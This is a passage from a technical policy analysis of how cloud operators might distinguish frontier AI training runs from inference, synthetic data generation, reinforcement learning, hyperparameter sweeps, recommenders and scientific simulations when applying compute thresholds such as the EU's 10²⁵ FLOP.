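Pichai didn't say how many chips Google uses for inference, so the fleet sizes in the table are estimates. For comparison, the Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has about 83,000 GB200 chips, each with a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Those chips could handle the example's 10¹⁵ tokens per month if they averaged around 40% of their peak. Meta achieved that level in training, but a fleet that spends most of its time on decode would probably need several such sites.

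The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* criticized an earlier total because it mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of real use. This is less of a drawback for compute accounting, which measures computing effort. A bigger problem is that the FLOP figures could be several times too high, because small models may handle many of the tokens, and a server can reuse the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text, which saves most of the arithmetic for that part. Even so, at 10 billion active parameters, Google's total is six times the EU threshold every month.

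### Arithmetic intensity and the 286-configuration test

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether an operator could distinguish inference from training by arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic). They used an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory, and ran a series of training jobs to establish the range of intensities for training. Of the 286 non-training configurations they compared, 101 (35.3%) fell within that range.

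| Work tested | Configurations | How it compares with training |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition with ResNet models | 95 | Enters the range as batches grow |
| Prefill with GPT-2 models | 115 | Almost the same intensity with 32-bit numbers |
| Decode with GPT-2 models | 30 | Stays memory-bound |
| ResNet-50 and GPT-2 in other number formats | 18 | The format shifts the intensity, often into the range |
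| ResNet-50 training without the backward pass and weight update | 9 | Keeps the forward computation of training |
| Image recognition with vision transformers | 19 | Enters the range with a single image |

The reason lies in how many tokens share each reading of the weights. When chips multiply a block of T tokens by a square weight matrix with n rows and n columns, they perform 2Tn² operations. At two bytes per number, they read 2n² bytes of weights and move another 4Tn bytes for the input and output. Dividing operations by bytes gives:

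Intensity ≈ T × n / (n + 2T)

In Llama 3 405B, n is 16,384 for many of the matrices. The intensity is 1 with one token, about 64 with 64 tokens, and about 1,600 with 2,000 tokens. A prompt of a few hundred tokens is therefore enough to pass the H100's level of around 300 and make prefill compute-bound. Training performs about three times as many operations per token as prefill, but its intensity is similar because the backward pass multiplies matrices of similar shapes and moves correspondingly more data.

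Large image batches have the same effect. A ResNet applies the same small filters at every position in every image, so a larger batch allows more computation each time the filters are read from memory. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much like tokens. A common setting produces 196 patches per image, so even a single image can bring these models' computation per memory read into the range typical of training.

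Decode behaves differently because each user contributes only one token per pass. Sixty-four users bring the intensity to 64 for the weights, but each user also has a cache that other users' tokens cannot share. For Llama 3 405B and 64 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, the chips read about 330 gigabytes of cache on top of 810 gigabytes of weights, which lowers the intensity to about 50. A company could decode for several hundred users with short conversations and get closer to the compute-bound range, so low intensity is typical of decode but not guaranteed.

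Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for difficult cases, and a different selection would change the share, so the 35.3% does not estimate how often an operator would mistake inference for training. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, and the training runs in the comparison used 32-bit numbers, while developers train and serve large models mostly with 16-bit or smaller formats. However, the shared-weights explanation also applies to large models. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a single measure of intensity is not enough and that a classifier has to follow the readings over time.

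How much an inference fleet resembles training depends on its mix of work. A service that summarizes long documents spends much of its time on prefill, so it looks more like training than a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions. Many replicas alternate between prefill and decode within fractions of a second, so an averaged reading falls between the levels of the two phases.

Energy is a more promising measure in theory. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and that a developer cannot avoid the extra energy use without giving up the weight updates. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference drew less power than training. But an operator doesn't normally know how many tokens a customer has processed, and an inference fleet that handles three times as many tokens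 as a training run of the same model will use about as much energy.

### Synthetic data generation

A developer that generates training data runs an inference fleet that serves no users. It puts millions of prompts in a queue, and copies of the model work through them. Since nobody is waiting for a particular answer, the developer can use batches as large as memory allows and keep the chips busy day and night. The load has no daily cycle, and there may be little internet traffic because the results go into storage.

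A synthetic data generation job lacks the signs that come from users, and it resembles training in its steady load and high utilization, at least when utilization is measured as time busy. It still differs from training in that it exchanges no gradients and saves no checkpoints, so storage records could help tell the two apart. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model for which DatologyAI, its data supplier, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. At about four bytes of text per token, that is about 32 terabytes before compression. This is about half the upper limit for one checkpoint in the Llama 3 run, and DatologyAI could write it gradually as the text was generated.

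DatologyAI made most of this text, about 6.5 trillion tokens, by having models rephrase web pages. About another trillion tokens were multilingual, and about 800 billion were code. The company used clusters with different types of GPU, which is practical for generation because the replicas work independently. A synchronized training run would normally be limited by its slowest chips, so a mixture of chip types in one job suggests inference.

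*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers from the French company PleIAs and several universities, provides the most complete account of the computing behind a synthetic dataset. The dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens and is based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The researchers first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples, in 81,264 calls that produced 133 million tokens. They fine-tuned smaller models on these examples, so that one could write questions about a passage and another could write reasoned answers. Then they ran the smaller models over the articles on a large scale and trained several new models on the result.

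The final dataset took 6,144.6 H100-hours. The PleIAs researchers did not measure utilization for every job and assumed 20% of the 16-bit peak:

6,144.6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.894 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.2 ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The inference formula gives a rough estimate of the compute. A model with 12 billion parameters (the size of the one that wrote the questions) would have used 2 × 12 billion × 80 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, to write all 80 billion tokens. The models also had to read source passages, so the total could plausibly be about twice as high, which is still less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold.

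The researchers recorded 16,044 H100-hours for this project, including development. Generation used 10,804 of them and training used 4,936. Other projects report a smaller share for generation. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that data generation took 26.7% of GPU time with a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Training's share grew with model size, but two small models are a weak basis for predictions about frontier projects.

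The choice of generator can change the total compute far more than the amount of text can. DatologyAI's approach builds on BeyondWeb, which found diminishing returns from rephrasing models above about 3 billion parameters, according to *It's All Training*. If a model of this size read 8 trillion tokens and wrote another 8 trillion, it would need about 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold. A generator with 405 billion active parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text. Because the EU counts synthetic data generation, using the larger generator would put the new model over the threshold before its training began.

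Small generators are common in published research. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the standard experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model to rephrase about 10.5 billion tokens, mixed the result with the same amount of original text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens. Hugging Face, which hosts the resulting 486-billion-token dataset, says the whole effort took 90 experiments and 12.7 GPU-years. That is about 111,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 16,384 chips for less than seven hours.

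Larger public projects are planned. EuroHPC JU, the European body that runs shared supercomputers, describes a proposal to use about 2.9 million H100-hours to generate synthetic data, including about 100 million samples of written-out reasoning. At 20% of peak, this would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling, at 100% of peak, is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. An operator that flagged every rental with a ceiling above that threshold would flag this one, although the chips would mostly be used to generate text for public datasets.

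### Generation within reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines generation and training in the same job. A language model generates multiple attempts, called rollouts, at a problem such as a mathematical question or a programming task. A program or another model scores them. Training then updates the weights to make the successful kinds of answer more likely, and the updated model generates the next set of attempts.

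Generating responses, known as rollouts, can take up most of a training job's time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that rollouts took 91% of total training time for a large mathematics model and 84% for a large programming model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% when the limit rose to 32,000 tokens or more. *ReFlow* (2026) cites earlier work that put the share at around 80%. An operator that sampled such a job at random moments would therefore mostly see inference, even though the job as a whole is training.

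*RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that rollouts are usually memory-bound because of their length, while weight updates are compute-bound. When the two phases take turns on the same chips, the update has to wait for the longest response. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. A power trace of such a job should show activity falling gradually as the responses end, then a burst of intense work, which differs from both ordinary inference and the regular steps of pre-training.

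Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, even where it takes 91% of the time. If the chips reach 40% of their peak during the remaining 9%, the training updates use 3.6% of the chips' peak capacity over the whole period and generation uses another 1.2%, for an average utilization of about 5%.

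On 10,000 H100s over 30 days, this would amount to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator who saw that the job was training and assumed the usual 40% utilization for the whole month would estimate 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times the real figure. This calculation leaves out details such as attempts that the developer discards and additional passes to score them, but the error would remain large.

Many developers now separate generation from training. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one group of chips generates continuously while another trains on whatever has finished. *Part II* (2025), a paper about training software called ROLL Flash, compares the two groups to a producer and a consumer and describes a limit on how far the generating model may lag behind the latest version. *Miles v0.1* (2026), also about training software, describes a system in which the two groups must use different chips and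 the generating group pauses only to load new weights. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) assigns the groups different types of GPU, because generation depends mainly on memory speed and training on arithmetic speed.

An operator that looked only at the generating group would see something very close to a data generation job. The most useful difference may be that the group receives new weights repeatedly during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each full update sends about 200 gigabytes to every replica. An ordinary fleet loads weights when a replica starts or when the company releases a new version. The operator could see this pattern in network records without inspecting the content. It would be much harder to see if the developer trained only a small set of added weights, because the updates would be smaller.

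The operator is better off looking for the chips that do the training, provided the customer rents them from the same operator as the chips that generate the data. If the customer uses two operators, one hosts a large inference job that regularly receives data from outside, and the other hosts a training job that may be too small to attract attention.

### Which model the output is for

The volume of generated text is a poor indicator of the size of the model it will help train. The SYNTH project spent more than twice as many GPU-hours on generation as on training, and its largest model had about 1 billion active parameters. DatologyAI's 8 trillion tokens went into a far larger model, but generating them may have taken little computation if the rephrasing models were small. An operator could confidently classify both jobs as inference and still misjudge which one was helping to train the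 larger model.

If a customer writes generated text to storage and a training cluster at the same operator later reads it, access logs may connect the two jobs. But text is easy to move. Sending 32 terabytes over a link of 70 gigabits per second takes about an hour, and the buyer of a dataset may train its model with another operator months later. In the SYNTH project, part of the generation ran on Google's servers through ordinary calls to Gemini, while the fine-tuning and training ran on a separate H100 cluster. Google could count the calls and tokens, but the size of the models later trained on the output was decided elsewhere.

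## Hyperparameter sweeps and other collections of small training runs

Before training a language model, a developer chooses settings that training doesn't adjust, called hyperparameters. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model's parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text used in each step. Training can become unstable and fail if the learning rate is too high, and progress is slow if it is too low. In a hyperparameter sweep, the developer trains many models with different settings and keeps the settings that work best.

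Every run in a sweep is real training, with gradients, weight updates and checkpoints, so a classifier that labels it "training" is correct. But an operator that adds the runs together and reports them as one frontier run overstates how large any single run was.

### Why developers start small

A full-scale sweep would take far too much compute. Testing 120 combinations of settings on Llama 3 405B would take 120 × 3.8 × 10²⁵, or about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers therefore sweep small models and extrapolate with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its performance or its best settings. *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that formulas fitted to models with fewer than 60 million parameters still held at 33 billion.

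Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, ran one of the largest documented sweeps, mostly at the Chinese AI company StepFun. They arrived at two formulas, in which N is the number of parameters (without the table that converts tokens to vectors) and D is the number of training tokens:

- Learning rate ≈ 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307
- Batch size in tokens ≈ 0.58 × D^0.571

Li and colleagues tested the formulas on a case they had kept out of the fitting, a model with 1.07 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens for this model. Li and colleagues report that these settings produced an error within 0.09% of the lowest they found by exhaustive search. For the 16.55 trillion tokens in Meta's plan for Llama 3, the batch-size formula gives about 20 million tokens, fairly close to the 16 million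 that Meta used. This extrapolates to 165 times as much text, and one match could be luck, but it shows what developers hope to get from small runs. A companion paper with the same main title, *Predictable Scale* (2025), uses small experiments to predict the performance of large models.

### 3,700 models in a million hours

Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models from scratch on about 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly one million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. They varied the model size, the amount and mixture of data, and the architecture. They trained 120 copies of the largest conventional model with different learning rates and batch sizes.

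An average run took about 270 chip-hours, or a day and a half on a server with eight chips. The largest run used 1.07 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens:

6 × 1.07 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a fifteen-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole sweep used at most one million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the threshold.

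None of the models used more than 1.24 billion parameters on each token, so by the training formula the sweep's 100 trillion tokens actually required at most about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the ceiling. Low utilization is normal for this kind of work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes it to waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging. An operator that assumed the 40% utilization typical of a large training run would overestimate this sweep's FLOP by at least a factor of two.

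### Largest run, account total or capacity

StepFun would have needed about 1,400 chips to finish the sweep in 30 days. Whether an operator should report such a customer depends on what the rule counts. The table compares the sweep at two speeds with two uses of the 16,384 H100s from the earlier example.

| Customer | Largest run (FLOP) | Account total, at most (FLOP) | Capacity held (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
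| The sweep in one month, on 1,400 chips | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 22 million |
| The sweep in two months, on 700 chips | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 11 million |
| 64 equal training jobs on 16,384 chips for 70 days | 6 × 10²³ | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 259 million |
| One training job on the same 16,384 chips | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 259 million |

The EU, California and New York apply their thresholds to individual models, so the compute used in a customer's largest run is the closest match to what they regulate. Only the last of the four customers has a run above 10²⁵. Of the three quantities, this one is also the hardest to measure, because it doesn't appear in billing records.

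The ceiling on the account's total compute is the same for the last two customers. Even three sweeps like StepFun's would have a combined ceiling of 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although none of their 11,100 models would have used more than 10²¹ FLOP.

Capacity is the easiest to check, and the operator knows it before any work begins. But the capacity a customer needs depends on how fast it wants to finish. A Chinese company that rented the chips in Malaysia would push the data center over the US export rule's limit of 12 million TPP if it did the sweep in one month, but not if it took two months to train the same models.

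There is still a case for watching capacity, the speed at which a customer can compute. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer could train one model in stages, using several operators or accounts, so that none of the separate totals reaches the threshold. Each stage would still need a large cluster, so the customer's capacity might reveal the training.

### Telling the runs apart

Separate runs don't exchange gradients with each other, so network traffic is the best guide to the size of the largest run. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) used this on a training platform at Huawei Cloud, whose engineers knew which machines each tenant had rented but not how many jobs the tenant was running or which machines each job used.

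The method starts by treating each chip as a separate group. When network records show data passing between two chips, the method merges their groups. Traffic inside a server never reaches the network switches, so a second pass merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Each remaining group should be one job.

Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of records was enough to identify every training job correctly. They could also reconstruct the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3%, using the bursts of gradient traffic that end each step. These results come from a platform built for training, with tenants who had no apparent reason to hide anything, so an operator of a general-purpose cloud shouldn't expect perfect accuracy.

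The method can also go wrong in predictable ways. If two jobs share the same servers, with four chips each in every server, the second pass merges them into one. A run that fits inside one server sends no gradients over the network. Models the size of StepFun's are small enough for this, so an operator might see 175 busy servers that hardly communicate with each other. Small inference replicas would look similar. But if the operator only needs to rule out a frontier run, the lack of traffic between servers is good evidence whatever the servers are doing.

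Timing and storage also help distinguish a sweep from a frontier run. StepFun's runs processed between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens each, so they would have finished at very different times. A frontier run uses its chips for the same period and saves much larger checkpoints. Training software commonly saves about 14 bytes per parameter, including running averages needed to resume the job, so a checkpoint takes about 15 gigabytes for a model with 1.07 billion parameters and 5.7 terabytes for one with 405 billion.

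None of these signs is fully reliable. Equally large runs that start together will also end at about the same time. Some training methods let groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their weights, so a large run could look like several small ones in one minute of records. The operator would need to follow the traffic for hours to see the connection.

Training jobs are even harder to identify on shared clusters. *MonkeyTree* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that network congestion slowed up to 36.1% of training jobs. Congestion lengthens the affected jobs' steps and makes their timing less regular. Some schedulers try to have one job communicate while another computes, which smooths the cluster's total traffic. *MonkeyTree* instead proposes moving running jobs to other servers. In coarse records, a job that moves would look like one run ending and another beginning.

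The most serious mistake would be to overlook a frontier run that shares a cluster with a sweep. If the tenant with 16,384 chips used 12,000 for one model and the rest for small experiments, most of its jobs would be small, with staggered starts and small checkpoints, and the account would look like a sweep. Over 70 days, at the speed Meta achieved, the large run would reach 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch it, the operator has to look for the largest connected group of chips rather than judge the account by its typical job.

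### Fine-tuning platforms with many customers

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples and gets back an adapted model, and the company handles the hardware. If the company rents its chips from a cloud operator, the operator sees one account that trains models day and night for thousands of unrelated customers.

Suppose a typical customer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in about five hours at 30% of their peak. A platform would need to run about 238,000 such jobs to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Around 1,100 chips could complete them in a year, so the total compute on a successful, modest-sized platform's account could exceed the threshold every year, and any flags based on that total would be false positives.

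An operator can use network traffic to tell these jobs apart, as with the runs in a sweep, as long as each job has its own chips. But a platform could instead keep one shared copy of a model and train a small set of added weights for each customer. Chips working for different customers would then exchange data, and a method like Huawei's would count them as one job. The platform knows how many customers it has, so asking it to declare the number might be easier than inferring it from network records.

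### Recommender training

Companies other than frontier developers also have large clusters. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Online shops, social networks and video services train models on a large scale, and many of these models are recommenders, which the US export rule partly exempts.

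A conventional recommender stores a list of numbers for every user and product in very large tables. For each training example, it looks up a few rows and passes them through a fairly small neural network. The tables are too big for one chip, so they are split across many chips, which must constantly send each other rows. An operator would see synchronized steps, full memory and heavy traffic between servers, much as in language model training.

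The training formula greatly overestimates the arithmetic here because each example uses only a small share of the parameters. For a recommender with a trillion parameters in its tables and 100 million in its neural network, an operator that put the full trillion into the formula would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of about 10,000. Server readings would help, since table lookups cause a lot of memory traffic and little arithmetic. However, some companies now build recommenders with the same kind of network as language models, and these do far more arithmetic per example.

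Recommenders also need frequent updates as tastes and products change. A company may continue training the same model for years, so the run may have no obvious end. The account's total computation would keep growing, even if the amount added each day was small.

### How developers divide their computing

Final training runs account for a small share of what frontier developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. By this estimate, those final runs made up about 7% of the total, other research and development two thirds, and inference a little over a quarter.

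The estimate is rough. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. They presumably exclude the inference that Microsoft ran for its own products with OpenAI's models. Besides sweeps, the two thirds also includes synthetic data generation and models that OpenAI never released, some of which may have been large.

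Denain and Wu later applied the same approach to two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

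These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the arithmetic is probably smaller.

More recent figures list serving customers separately from other computing, but they don't list final runs separately. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes some inference, because Anthropic runs Claude for its own work. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on research and development computing and $2.7 billion on inference.

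Zitron (2026) published details from OpenAI's accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that research and development cost $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. The research and development total includes costs other than computing, so it can't extend the series.

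An operator can't rely on contracts to determine what each chip is used for. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, so the same rented cluster could serve customers one week and run experiments the next.

The 2024 estimate also shows how far an account's total compute can exceed that of its largest run. At $2 per H100-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research and development would buy about 2.3 billion hours. Even at 10% of peak performance, those hours would provide 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times California's threshold for a single model.

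### A sweep as advance notice

A regulator might want that flag, because OpenAI trains frontier models and its experiments help it prepare for them. If developers use small runs to plan large ones, a regulator who learns of a big sweep could ask about safety testing and security before any frontier run that follows. The US proposal of September 2024 also covered companies' plans.

This is a good reason to talk to customers who run large sweeps, but a weak reason to report the sweeps as frontier training. StepFun's study produced formulas that any developer can use, and its largest run used about 1/60,000 as much compute as Llama 3 405B. An operator can't tell from the sweep alone whether a run of that size will follow. A series of steadily larger runs, together with an order for many more chips, would be much stronger evidence.

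A developer can also prepare for a frontier run without running a large sweep itself. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, so the evidence is thin. If Denain and Wu are right, a regulator that relied on sweeps for advance notice would be most likely to miss companies that are catching up.

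A rule could require advance notice, for example by making customers with enough capacity declare any planned training run above a threshold. A flagged sweep would then be a reason to check the declaration. If the rule is instead based on the computation used to train one model, the same flag is a false positive, even if a frontier run follows six months later.

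## Scientific simulation and rendering

An operator that flags a weather model or a simulation of the universe as frontier training has misidentified the type of job, since neither involves any training. This can happen because the largest simulations can show, for days, all the signs that Heim and colleagues expected of a frontier run. Rendering, which calculates images from a description of a scene, shares fewer of these signs.

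### One step of a simulation

A simulation divides space into regions, assigns each chip a region, and advances the whole system in small time steps. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest simulations, a run of the ICON climate model on the German supercomputer JUPITER. It used 20,480 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a conventional processor (CPU) with a GPU of the H100's generation. ICON covered the globe with about 336 million columns of air, or about 16,400 per chip.

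Each step covers 10 seconds of weather. Each chip calculates new values for wind, temperature and moisture in its own columns. The columns at the edge of its region depend on columns that other chips hold, so neighboring chips then send each other their edge values. These are usually a small part of the data. A chip that holds a cube with n cells along each side computes n³ cells but sends only the roughly 6n² on its surface, which is about 6/n of the total, or 6% when n is 100.

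Some calculations involve every region at once. ICON's ocean model solves equations that link the whole ocean surface, which takes a lot of global communication and little arithmetic. Other codes add up a quantity such as total energy, or find the highest wind speed to decide how long the next time step can be. These codes can use the same all-reduce operation as training, but on a few bytes instead of gigabytes. ICON also writes restart files, which serve the same purpose as training checkpoints and take up about 17.5 terabytes.

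Cosmology simulations are harder to divide among processors because every part of the universe pulls on every other part through gravity. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of four trillion particles on Frontier, a US supercomputer. The run, called Frontier-E, used 9,000 nodes with four AMD MI250X GPUs each. In each global step, the code calculates long-range gravity using a Fourier transform on a grid of 12,600³ points, which requires the nodes to redistribute the grid among themselves. Each GPU also holds copies of the particles just outside its region, so it can calculate short-range forces on its own for up to thousands of smaller steps before the next global one.

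### How it differs from a training step

The table compares both simulations with Meta's training run. The simulations' step lengths follow from their published speeds. ICON simulated 145.7 days per day, so 10 seconds of weather took about 0.07 seconds. Frontier-E completed 625 global steps in 196 hours.

| | ICON | Frontier-E | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,480 GH200 | 36,000 MI250X | 16,384 H100 |
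| Average step | 0.07 seconds | 19 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Main traffic | Edge values between neighbors | The gravity grid, between all nodes | Gradients, between all groups |
| One saved state | 17.5 terabytes | 150 to 180 terabytes | At most 65 terabytes |

Cycle length is a poor way to tell simulation from training. ICON's ocean and atmosphere exchange heat, water and carbon every 10 simulated minutes, or every 4.1 seconds of real time, which is well within the range for training steps. Klocke and colleagues tuned the model so that the GPUs would rarely wait for this exchange, but a less carefully tuned run could easily have a dip in power every few seconds.

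Changes over days or weeks are more useful for telling a simulation from training, because a training run repeats nearly the same step from start to finish. In the Frontier-E simulation, matter began spread almost evenly and then collapsed into clusters, so some GPUs ended up with much more work than others. The first steps took a few minutes each, compared with an average of 19 minutes. By the end, some nodes were also writing nearly twice as much data as others. A climate model's workload doesn't shift this way, because the amount of air in each region stays the same.

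Checkpoints don't distinguish simulation from frontier training well, either. Large machines break down every few hours whatever they are running, so Frontiere and colleagues saved the full state after every global step, usually in tens of seconds. An operator that treated bursts of writing over 50 terabytes as a sign of frontier training would have flagged their run 625 times in eight days.

Traffic between chips is better evidence. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) describes the traffic patterns of scientific computing and AI as very different, although both use all-reduce and related operations. *Resource Allocation in HyperX Networks* (2026) reports that chips in scientific computing commonly exchange data with their immediate neighbors. All-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends data to every other, occurs both in Fourier transforms and in AI models split across chips. An operator that saw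 only Frontier-E's global exchange might therefore mistake the job for a large mixture-of-experts model.

Traffic volume also helps distinguish simulation from training. If an ICON chip sent every variable on its edge once per step, at eight bytes per number, it would send about 4.5 megabytes per step, or 66 megabytes per second. The real figure is probably higher, because a climate model usually exchanges data several times within a step. In the Llama 3 run, each chip's share of the gradients was about 6.3 gigabytes every six seconds, or roughly a gigabyte per second. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) notes that one training step typically involves hundreds of separate collective operations, so an operator can't identify training by looking for a single exchange per step.

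All the chips in the ICON simulation are connected through their neighbors, so the method that Huawei Cloud used to separate the runs in a sweep would correctly identify a single job on 20,480 chips. The operator would still have to work out whether that job was a simulation or AI training.

### How much arithmetic simulations do

Large simulations do less arithmetic than one would expect from their chip counts. The Frontier-E simulation ran on more than twice as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3 and sustained 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Over 196 hours, that is at most 3.0 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

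The utilization percentages for this simulation and Meta's run are not directly comparable because they are measured against different peaks. Frontiere and colleagues report that the GPUs achieved 26.5 to 28% of their peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The 38 to 43% in Meta's run is relative to the peak of the 16-bit matrix units, which perform most of the arithmetic in AI. Frontiere and colleagues found similar utilization in a test on H100s, whose 32-bit peak is 67 trillion operations per second. The code would therefore perform about 18 trillion operations per second on each chip, compared with 400 trillion in Meta's run. The code's rate is less than 2% of the H100's 16-bit peak, so an operator that assumed 40% would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of about 22.

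ICON is memory-bound, and its most demanding part used about half of the available memory bandwidth. Klocke and colleagues say this is also why the GPUs don't need their full power allowance. An operator with server readings should see heavy memory traffic, mostly idle matrix units, and CPUs busy simulating the ocean.

Billing records may be enough to rule out a short simulation. The ICON benchmark covered only three simulated hours, which took 74 seconds, but Klocke and colleagues planned to simulate 13 months. At the same speed, that would take 2.7 days. The GPU in a GH200 has about the same 16-bit peak as an H100, so the ceiling for the whole run is:

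20,480 chips × 235,000 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about half the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and even the ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic falls just short of it. On these chips, the 16-bit ceiling passes the threshold after 5.7 days. A simulation that ran as long as Frontier-E would have a 16-bit ceiling above the threshold, and the operator would need telemetry or the customer's help to confirm that it wasn't AI training.

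Some simulations run much closer to a machine's peak. NERSC, a computing center of the US Department of Energy, reports that the materials code BerkeleyGW exceeded 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic on Frontier, one of the world's largest computers. Even at that rate, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take nearly four months.

### Ensembles, and 51,500 GPUs for two hours

Many scientific projects run an ensemble, a collection of separate simulations with different inputs, rather than one large simulation. A forecaster might run the same weather model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge. The simulations don't exchange data while they run, so an ensemble resembles a hyperparameter sweep or an inference fleet more than a frontier training run.

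The largest well-documented case on commercial clouds comes from IceCube, a neutrino observatory with about 5,160 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. On November 16, 2019, its physicists rented every GPU they could find on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds to simulate how light travels through the ice. Zverina's *SDSC, Wisconsin University IceCube Center Conduct GPU Cloudburst Experiment* reports that the run used about 51,500 GPUs across 28 cloud regions and lasted about two hours. WIPAC, the Wisconsin center that took part, gives 51,500 as the peak and shows the whole burst, including the rise and fall, taking about 200 minutes.

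This was three times the number of chips in the Llama 3 run, but the job did far less computation. The GPUs were of various types, with a combined 32-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the same as about 5,200 H100s. Even running at that peak for 200 minutes, they would have performed 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold. A rule of thumb such as "tens of thousands of accelerators" should therefore also specify a chip model and a duration.

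None of the three operators could have seen the full size of the job, since each had only its own part of the rental. But they wouldn't have needed to see it to rule out frontier training, because a frontier run can't use chips scattered over 28 regions on three continents with ordinary connections between them, and it takes much longer than two hours.

IceCube's later use of the cloud was less dramatic and probably more typical. According to UC San Diego, the team repeated the burst on an ordinary working day and thought it could do so a few times a week. *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds* (Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues, 2021) describes two weeks in which cloud GPUs roughly doubled the project's usual GPU supply, at a cost of about $58,000. The added capacity came to about 1.1 × 10²² operations.

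Memory use can also identify this kind of ensemble. *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022) reports that IceCube's production work consists of thousands of independent jobs, each using less than 5 gigabytes of GPU memory. Several jobs could therefore share one chip, whereas a large training job normally fills the memory of each chip it uses.

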